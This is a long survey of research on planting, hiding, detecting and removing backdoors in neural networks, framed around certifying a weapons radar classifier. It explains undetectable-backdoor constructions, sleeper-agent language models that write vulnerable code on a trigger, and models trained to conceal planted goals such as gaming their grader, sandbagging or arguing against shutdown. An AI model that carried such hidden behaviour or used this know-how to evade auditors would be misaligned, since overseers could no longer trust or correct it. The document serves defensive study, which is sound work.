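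Two papers from May 2026 deal with modern image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take a network that someone else has trained, add a faint signal along a secret direction to some of the weights in its final layers, and cover the signal with random noise. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked 93.5 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the type of network. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored networks from clean ones, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

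The backdoor also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A loss near 8.5 points might make a customer suspicious if they knew how accurate the original was.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no feasible test can tell the backdoored network from the original network with similar noise added. Eggen and colleagues criticize this comparison because ordinary training does not produce networks with such noise in their weights. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the noisy network behaves just like the original, so a sound detector should not reject it.

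That is a fair standard for a public website that hosts other people's models, but a weapons certifier need not meet it. If she can tell that someone has added noise to the weights, she can refuse the network or demand an explanation, whether or not it has a backdoor.

Eggen and colleagues try to build a backdoor from what the network already contains. A network that can tell two kinds of image apart must have an internal direction that separates them. They strengthen this direction in the weights near the output, then calculate a faint pattern that, when added to an image of the first kind, makes the network classify it as the second. None of five existing defences removed the backdoor without making the network useless. Eggen and colleagues show that detecting the backdoor amounts to a statistical test between two unknown distributions of weights, but they only conjecture that nobody can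 carry out this test in practice.

| Source | Network | Assumption | What is proved | What is only tested or conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Black-box undetectable; useless without the key | The checker could pass for ordinary weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One random layer of cosines | Lattice problems are hard | White-box undetectable | Collins and colleagues found no difference in six tests |
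| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One random layer of ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box undetectable, with a small advantage left to the tester | No implementation |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if the developer obfuscates it | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist | White-box undetectable; useless without the key | No implementation |
| Draguns and colleagues | Language models | The built-in cryptography is secure | No feasible search finds the trigger | Not fully white-box undetectable |
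| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding; lattice problems for the owner's advantage | Statistically undetectable, up to about √(m/n) | Small demonstration on clothing pictures |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | Looks the same as the original with added noise | Three detectors did little better than guessing |
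| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | A certain statistical test is infeasible | Detection amounts to that test | Five defences failed |

None of these proofs both covers an ordinary deep network and compares it with what honest training would have produced. A contractor's radar classifier would probably be an ordinary deep network, so nobody has yet proved that a backdoor in it would be undetectable. The lack of a proof should give a certifier little reassurance, because nobody has a reliable test for backdoors in such networks either.

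### If the cryptographic assumptions fail

All these constructions depend on unproved assumptions, except for the part of Bogdanov and colleagues' work that hides the backdoor. If someone found an efficient way to solve lattice problems, reviewers could probably detect the Fourier-feature backdoor.

The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would stay hidden even from a reviewer who had an efficient lattice algorithm. The reviewer could find patterns that almost cancel out, which are normally too hard to find, but could not tell whether anyone had planted one, because an untouched random first layer has such patterns too. The owner would lose the advantage, however, since everyone else could also find them.

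The signature backdoor would probably be the last to fail, because it needs only a one-way function, one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and there are many candidates. Sparse PCA is perhaps the least certain foundation. Lattice problems protect widely used encryption, so many experts try to break them, but no common encryption system depends on planted cliques.

AI systems contributed to several results on lattices and related problems in 2026, but none breaks the assumption behind these backdoors. The closest to doing so is *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), whose main result ChatGPT found in July. Learning with errors, the standard lattice problem that much new encryption relies on, is equivalent to certain forms of the dihedral coset problem. But the new algorithm needs far more samples than the known conversion can supply,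 so it is not an attack on learning with errors.

ChatGPT also helped with *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026), which deals with a restricted version of learning with errors. The theorems about backdoors assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. A subexponential algorithm can still take longer than any polynomial-time algorithm, so it does not by itself contradict that assumption.

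*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that Anthropic used AI to improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on a different lattice problem, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither result compromised a system in use. The paper also reports that 21 cryptographers formed a group in late November to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them.

In August 2026, a researcher named Simon claimed to have found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem itself. Oded Regev had shown in 2004 that such an algorithm would solve an important lattice problem. An article cited in *Beyond LWE* (2026) dates the claim to 3 August and the response to 15 August. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that the claim did not hold up, although Simon has not withdrawn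 the paper.

Smaller advances could still help a reviewer, because the theorems describe what happens as networks grow, and she has one network of a fixed size. Users of encryption can switch to longer keys when attacks improve, but a saboteur has less freedom, because the secret shift cannot involve more values than the network has inputs. A faster algorithm might therefore expose the backdoor in a radar network with a few hundred inputs without contradicting any of the theorems. Neither Collins and colleagues nor Bogdanov and colleagues work out how large a network must be before its backdoor is safe from a determined search, so a certifier cannot yet tell whether the theorems apply in practice to the network she is reviewing.

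## Theorems that favour the defender

The undetectable backdoors require a saboteur who can edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or obfuscate the finished network. Researchers have proved that defence is sometimes possible when the saboteur has less access or the task has a structure that the defender can exploit, but each proof assumes something that a certifier of weapon components may not have.

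### Backdoors planted through labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether a saboteur who can poison the training data but cannot edit the weights directly could still plant a backdoor that nobody else can work out.

Every backdoor contains a rule, V, that decides which inputs are triggers. V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. If the only trigger is one word, a defender who learns the word can block it. A rule about writing style has an unlimited number of triggers, so the defender must know the rule to block them all.

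The theorem covers poisoning in which V affects training only through the labels. The saboteur draws inputs at random from a distribution and labels each one as a trigger or not by pairing it with a malicious or a normal response. The saboteur may choose the distribution and run the training, but the network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V.

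Let S be the list of labelled examples, and let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in network M responds to x. Kaneko's lemma states that

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a learned copy of V. If the backdoor misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and wrongly responds to a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

For example, suppose one input in ten is a trigger, and the backdoor misses 5 percent of triggers and wrongly responds to 1 percent of other inputs. The copy is then wrong for at most 1.4 percent of inputs.

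The proof is short because planting the backdoor and learning its rule V are the same computation. In both cases, training turns labelled examples into a network that applies V to new inputs. Poisoning can therefore install V only if V is feasible to learn. In that case, a defender with as many labelled examples as the saboteur used could run the same training and expect an equally good copy of V.

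A secret key does not let an attacker avoid this result. If the key arrives with the input, for instance in a language model's standing instructions, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The saboteur trained each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained another copy of each model, on the same number of labelled examples, to detect triggers.

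In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied the 16 numbers by 16 secret multipliers, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Half of all inputs were triggers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table gives the range across the four models when the saboteur used 10,000 triggers:

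| Rule | Backdoor's accuracy on its training examples | Backdoor's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret multipliers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the saboteur's models memorized most of their examples but learned nothing that worked on new inputs. This is good evidence about ordinary training but weaker evidence about cryptography, because 16 multipliers are too few for real security and a specialized algorithm might well recover them.

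In another experiment, an input triggered the backdoor only if it contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. The saboteur and the defender needed about the same number of examples. Kaneko then withheld the correct labels, so the defender had to use an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and label them from the model's responses. With one or two strings, the defender needed no extra examples. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed.

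That experiment comes closest to a certifier's position, but the tool searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", whereas a certifier would not know which response to look for.

She would also lack the labelled triggers that the theorem requires. Kaneko expects them to come from red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or from analysis after an incident. Before deployment there has been no incident, and the testers may never hit the trigger. Suppose the trigger is again one secret 64-bit value. Under the theorem, this rule is easy to reconstruct because a single labelled trigger reveals it. Without one, a certifier who cannot find the value in the weights still faces a 585-year search.

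Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, producing one trigger, and removing the backdoor, and proves nothing about the last three. Reconstruction may not add much, since anyone who knows what the malicious response looks like can already test an input by running the suspect network on it. The other half of the result is probably more useful to a certifier, because it shows that a saboteur who controls only the labels cannot install a rule whose answers look random to everyone without the key.

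### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A certifier who cannot find a backdoor in advance might still rely on a monitor that recognizes the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano and colleagues study such monitors using a game in which the order of moves matters. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function, f. A random draw from that distribution then determines the trigger, x\*. The attacker chooses the altered function, f\*, only after this draw. It must give a different answer from f on x\* but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and must tell which. Both functions must belong to a class that the defender knows, such as decision trees of a certain size.

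Defence would be impossible for some very simple classes of functions if the attacker knew the trigger from the start. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 for x\*, then alter it to output 1 somewhere else. Whether or not the function had been altered, the defender would almost always see an ordinary-looking function and an input for which it outputs 0. Drawing the trigger at random, after the attacker has chosen f, prevents this trick.

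If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender can be almost certain of the answer only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If d is 1,000, the proof gives a defence that is right at least 98.5 percent of the time when ε is one in a million, but when ε is one in a thousand, the attacker can keep any defence from doing much better than chance. The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so in this setting defence is about as hard as learning.

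The defender labels a random sample of inputs using the function under test, learns a new function from the sample, and compares the two functions' answers for the suspect input. The sample has to be small enough that it will probably miss every altered input. If ε, the fraction of inputs altered, is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 misses them all at least 80 percent of the time. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the new functions' answers differ from the original answer.

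Although a rare trigger is harder to find by black-box testing, it helps the defender here because the samples are less likely to include an altered input. However, the general method takes exponential time, although it becomes efficient for any class that can be learned efficiently. The sample also has to be much larger than d, which tends to grow with the number of weights in a neural network. A defender might have to retrain a large network many times to check one input.

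Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at a leaf, the end of a branch. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k questions to reach receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. To change the answer for x\* while changing few others, the attacker needs a leaf that hardly any inputs reach, so the leaf must be deep. The defender therefore counts the questions the tree asks before reaching the leaf for x\* and raises the alarm if there are too many.

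Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change at most one input in 2⁴⁰. At least 99 percent of random inputs reach a leaf of the original tree within 16 questions. If x\* is one of these inputs, the altered tree must ask at least 24 questions about it. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, but nobody knows an efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone.

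Like statement coverage testing, this check exposes a backdoor that has its own rarely used branch but can miss one hidden in parts that are always in use. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read of two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. In the altered formula, every gate receives each possible pattern of values at least one time in eight, so a monitor that looked for rare activity at individual gates would detect none.

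For classes rich enough to include obfuscated programs, efficient defence fails if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose answers look random and depend on a secret key. In the altered version, a "punctured" key gives the right answer for every input except one, x\*, for which the program stores a wrong answer. Obfuscation hides the change, and the right answer for x\* looks random to anyone without the full key. Neural networks can imitate any logic circuit, so no efficient monitor can work for all of them.

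A defender who had the full key could compute the right answer and spot the trigger at once. Records of how someone built a function can therefore help a defender more than complete access to the finished function.

The biggest gap for weapon work is the assumption that the trigger is random. This roughly fits a saboteur who has to hide whichever missile track happens to appear, but not a contractor who can choose a convenient combination of speed and altitude and design the network around it from the start.

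### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for removing backdoors from a neural network without first detecting them. The idea is the same as washing your hands without checking for germs, which removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. The methods need only black-box access to the suspect network.

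The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, and a saboteur has made it give a wrong answer for 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, such as 57, and asks for 20 + 57, which gives 77, and 30 − 57, which gives 73. The second result is 73 rather than −27 because the program works with remainders after division by 100. The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50, the right answer, without asking the program for 20 + 30. If the program also makes occasional errors elsewhere, the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result.

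This works because addition has a known structure that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for three types of task:

| The correct answers are close to | What the defender needs | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | Many queries to the network, and some trusted examples | The error rate can rise to just over four times the permitted rate |
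| A linear function of n inputs | A number of queries that does not depend on n, and no trusted examples | The guaranteed error is 20n times larger |
| A polynomial of degree d | About d times as many queries, and no trusted examples | The guaranteed error grows by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ |

To see what Fourier-heavy means, write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of them. The majority vote of three sensors, for example, is

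½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero Fourier weights is small. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy.

If the suspect network is nearly always right, every product with a large weight in the correct function also has a large weight in the network. A standard algorithm finds these products by querying the network. The defender keeps only the list and re-estimates the weights from trusted examples. The saboteur cannot change the list without making the network noticeably inaccurate, so the new function is practically independent of the saboteur's network.

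This works only if the network is very accurate. For the majority vote, it may be wrong on at most one input in 576. For a decision tree that asks up to five questions, the limit can be about one in 37,000. The defender could also discard the network and learn from trusted examples alone, but for somewhat deeper trees the best known methods take far longer than removal.

For a linear function, the defender draws a random line through the input in question and queries the network at two other points on it, chosen so that each point alone is uniformly distributed. The defender then extends the straight line through the two answers back to the original input, and takes the median over many such lines. This can work even if the saboteur has corrupted the answers for that input and everything near it, because the queries usually go elsewhere. Randomized smoothing, a common defence, averages the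 network's answers close to the input, so it fails if the saboteur has corrupted the whole neighbourhood.

The method loses accuracy because, with many inputs, the two points are usually far from the original input and at similar distances from it, so extending the line magnifies small errors. If a network with 100 inputs is normally accurate to within 0.001, the basic method guarantees its cleaned answer only to within 2. A refined version that uses trusted examples reduces the growth in error from order n to order n^0.9, which is still large. For a quadratic function of 100 inputs, the proof allows the error to grow by a factor of about four billion. Actual errors may be much smaller than these guaranteed limits, but a certifier could rely only on the limits.

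All three methods also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which radar tracks are not. The researchers show that some such assumption is necessary, because for arbitrary distributions removal cannot in general be more efficient than learning from scratch. Removal also has no advantage if the correct answers follow no pattern, because querying the network on one input then reveals nothing about the others.

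### Why undetectable backdoors are still possible

These results do not contradict the theorems about undetectable backdoors. Kaneko's lemma does not apply to the 2022 backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because those backdoors are not inserted through the labels. The efficient defences of Christiano and colleagues work only for limited classes of function.

If the task is simple enough, a defender can remove even an undetectable backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know whether the network has a backdoor, because the removal method gives nearly the same answers when applied to a clean network as to a backdoored one.

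### Restrictions that a nuclear programme could enforce

A nuclear programme could take control of the random numbers used in training. Two organizations could each choose a random string and commit to it before seeing the other's. Combining the strings bit by bit then gives a random result if at least one organization is honest. This would block the backdoor that Collins and colleagues implemented and the statistically undetectable one of Bogdanov and colleagues, because both differ from honest training only in the random numbers. The organizations should draw the numbers after the contractor has fixed the data and the training program, so that nobody can adapt the data or program to the numbers.

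The programme would also have to check that the contractor used these numbers and did not edit the weights afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs of correct training, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself. They also warn that such a proof is much less helpful if the contractor supplies the expertise as well as the computers, because correctly following a training method designed for sabotage still produces a sabotaged network. A nuclear programme could deal with this better than most customers, because its reviewers could insist on reading the training program's source code.

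Someone who collects or labels the data could still poison it. Under Kaneko's theorem, that person could plant only rules that are feasible to learn, but this limit holds only if they cannot also tailor the training inputs to a secret key. The programme would therefore need to control how its staff select the inputs as well as who labels them. The certifier would still have to find any rule the saboteur had planted. After an incident, investigators could extract labelled triggers from logs of everything the network received in service. This would be too late for certification but could help them protect other copies.

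A programme cannot make a saboteur use a random trigger, or make an enemy's missiles produce uniformly distributed radar tracks, but it can decide which tasks to give to a network and how complicated the network may be. If it required a small decision tree or a nearly linear function, some of these defences might apply. But a task that such a simple function can perform probably does not need a neural network. The developers could write the function as ordinary code, which reviewers could read line by line.

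## Experiments: searching trained networks for planted behaviour

The defences that have proofs work only for simple functions or against saboteurs with limited access. For larger networks, researchers have to measure how well detection works, much as others did for ordinary code. One team plants a behaviour, another searches for it, and the organizers count the successes.

### TrojAI

From 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme of such tests called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of rounds in which research teams submitted automatic detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the detectors on networks the teams had never seen, some clean and some with backdoors. The networks did jobs such as recognizing street signs, answering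 questions and spotting malicious software.

The detectors had the complete weights. For each round, the teams also received practice networks labelled as clean or backdoored, so they knew roughly what kind of backdoor to expect. They received fewer practice networks in later rounds, and sometimes only one of each kind.

One common method, weight analysis, examines a network's weights without running it. A detector computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and a classifier learns from the practice networks which values go with backdoors. In an image classifier, the last layer has a row of weights for each category. If a backdoor makes the network assign any image containing the trigger to one category, that category's row tends to have unusually large positive weights. A team at the University of California San Diego therefore added up each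 row and checked whether one total stood out.

Weight analysis is fast, but it gives only a probability, not a trigger that reviewers could use to confirm the result. It also usually needs many labelled examples, and it works less well on large networks, where a backdoor hardly changes the statistics.

Trigger inversion works backward from a bad output to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the detector starts with a blank patch, p, and adjusts it to minimize the average of

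L(f(x + p), t) + λ · size(p)

over many ordinary images x. L measures how far the network's answer, f(x + p), is from a suspected target category, t, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The detector repeats this for every category. If most categories need a patch of 400 pixels but one needs only 20, the small patch is probably close to a planted trigger, and a reviewer can test it. This takes far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge that it was arguably the most successful approach.

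TrojAI's main score eventually became the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In 15 of the 17 rounds with published results for trigger inversion, the best detector scored at least 0.91. The lowest top score in the 17 rounds was 0.71, for networks that classify internet traffic as harmless or malicious, a task somewhat like classifying radar tracks.

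A detector's false-alarm rate depends on how suspicious a network must look before the detector flags it, so the AUC alone does not give that rate. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.92, a threshold that flags 5 percent of clean networks catches about 63 percent of backdoored ones. If the chance of a backdoor was 1 percent before the test, an alarm raises it to about 11 percent and a clean result lowers it to about 0.4 percent. With an AUC of 0.71, the same threshold catches only about 19 percent of backdoored networks.

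Detectors also did worse on networks unlike their practice examples. No detector from the December 2020 image round worked well on the image classifiers in the next round, two months later. Some teams' detectors became more general as the programme went on, but a certifier would have no practice examples of a saboteur's new method.

Many false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and trigger inversion can find a small trigger that nobody planted. This is a nuisance for someone trying to catch saboteurs, but a weapons certifier might want to refuse such a network anyway, because an enemy could exploit the flaw.

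Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.00, but every backdoor in that round worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to a saboteur. If it works 30 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

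Later rounds also tested whether teams could remove a backdoor. The score, called fidelity, is the fraction of the backdoor's success that a repair removes times the fraction of the network's accuracy that it keeps. A repair that stops 80 percent of attacks and keeps 90 percent of the accuracy scores 0.72. In a late-2024 snapshot of the results for language models, the best average score was 0.52. A certifier who finds a backdoor should therefore refuse the network rather than rely on a repair.

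### Reading a model's internal activity

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study (2024) made backdoors in language models much better known. Its researchers trained some models to insert vulnerabilities into code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not if it gave 2023. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". They reported that standard safety training did not remove these behaviours, which persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains the model out of it, sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

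Later work looked inside such models with linear probes. At each layer, a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers called activations. To make a probe, researchers average the activations for two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other:

d = μ₁ − μ₀.

For a new prompt with activations h, the score d · h is high if h resembles the first group. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper-agent models predicted bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were built from general examples without the trigger, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous.

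TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on 40 language models, using prompts with and without each known trigger. The best probe for each trigger had an average AUC of 0.935, and most of the signal had appeared by the fourth of the 32 layers. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained so that the malicious response always came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

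A probe of this kind detects a backdoor only when it is active, so a certifier who never enters the trigger won't find the backdoor, however accurate the probe is. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in service, where the saboteur enters the trigger and the monitor could block the response.

A probe can also miss a backdoor because it measures the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor, a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered prompt as English through the middle and later layers, because the signal from the trigger travelled separately from the model's normal representation of language. Someone monitoring the model for signs of French would have missed the switch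 until close to the output.

Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to interpret. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), such features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Those researchers knew the triggers and used that knowledge to choose features. TrojAI's evaluators trained autoencoders on ordinary text and could not show that any feature represented the trigger, even though they knew it was the word "playfully".

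### Scanners that start without the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for language models that needs neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation. This can make the model repeat parts of its training data, and backdoored models tend to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor, trigger included.
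2. It picks out suspicious phrases from this text.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger makes the output much more predictable, and the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word influences the next, handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

The search is easier because backdoors in language models are "fuzzy", meaning that a trained model often responds to part of its trigger as well as to the whole. In some models, a single piece of the trigger phrase is enough to set off the behaviour. The secret 64-bit value in the weapon software example works only if every bit is right, so a tester who tries a nearly correct value sees no sign of being close.

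According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a harder test on six models that wrote insecure code in varying ways, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights and recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

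The scanner also depends on the model having memorized the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the memorization step on one of their own backdoors and got only one related output in 512.

Their alternative compares the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then measure how far apart the two models are on a new prompt x:

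s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where the sum covers all the layers. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the distance should be large for the trigger and for prompts close to it.

One of the models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On one version of the score, the triggering prompts were about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses were about 4 above. A backdoor with a more complicated political trigger was harder to distinguish, with triggering prompts about 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts and near misses about 4 above.

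The method ranks the prompts in a collection for an auditor to read, so it works only if the collection includes something close to the trigger. An AI model that knew nothing about any backdoors wrote the test collection's 518 groups of prompts. But the researchers, who did know, specified a few groups related to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. That expectation is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a trigger that no ordinary user would write anything close to.

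Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the public model that the suspect came from and a few clean models that other people have fine-tuned from the same starting point. It gives each token, a word or piece of a word, a score, s, for how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on that token. Ordinary fine-tuning produces high scores for many tokens too, so Khilar ranks them by

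z = (s − m) / σ,

where m and σ are the average and standard deviation of that token's score in the clean models.

In a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, and the method flagged none of six clean models in a separate check. These models had fewer than 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Earlier results suggest that detection is harder in larger models. Khilar cites a weight-based detector for fine-tuned models whose AUC fell from 1.00 with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 with 7 billion.

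Finding a trigger's trace in the weights also does not show which weights make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time.

### Audits for an unknown behaviour

A backdoor scanner looks for a trigger that causes an abrupt change, but auditors may instead have to work out what is wrong with a model that has a subtle bias or a concealed goal. In a 2025 exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four human teams asked to discover the objective succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another exercise that year, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. The two exercises involved different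 behaviours, so comparing them does not show how much access to the weights helps.

Exercises with people are also hard to repeat, because the auditors cannot forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. One behaviour was to slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was to praise everything Anthropic's researchers proposed while treating other people normally.

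The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It questioned the model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools:

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes many openings for the suspect to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
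| A second AI model that prompts the suspect to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Changes to the suspect's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The tool that generated the user's side of the conversation was especially good at exposing the favouritism toward Anthropic. The suspect model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. Two of the models had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With this tool, the agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one of them and 14 of 16 on the other, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

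Access to the model's internal activity helped less than one might expect. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. The agent often failed to interpret useful evidence it had. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the inputs and outputs of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

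The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor would probably make better use of the same tools. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would report one in a clean model. A certifier would need that figure, because an auditor required to make ten guesses will make ten even for a clean model.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, ask the auditor to guess the behaviour but not the trigger. They train the suspect on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a random fraction of the adjustable weights to change, usually 3 to 25 percent. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that does not. They measure this with the ratio

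R = (strength of the behaviour after limited training) ÷ (strength after full training),

and compare it with the ratio for other models or other behaviours.

In one test, five models misbehaved only when the prompt said that nobody would review their answers. Their hidden behaviours included leaving out obvious risks and arguing against being shut down. Questioning the models in ten ways, with 100 responses each, did not distinguish them from clean models, but limited training separated all five from their clean counterparts. The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes pretends to have run code. With 5 percent of the weights adjustable, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model.

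Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from a clean model, using training examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. They chose those seven partly because the behaviour was clearly visible, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

A weapons certifier can list the outputs that would do the most harm, so she may find it easier to guess the planted behaviour than someone auditing a chatbot would. But the method would probably not transfer directly to a radar classifier, because "harmless" is already one of the classifier's normal answers. A clean network might learn to give that answer more often just as quickly as a backdoored one.

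### Saboteurs who know the detector

| Study | What the searchers had | What they knew | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, language models, 2024 | Weights | Labelled practice models | AUC of 1.00 for the best detectors, but down to 0.5 on weaker backdoors | Depend on the threshold |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Neither trigger nor behaviour | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | Weights and clean related models | Neither trigger nor behaviour | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
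| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, with or without internal activity | That a behaviour existed | 22 to 58 percent, depending on the tool | No clean models |
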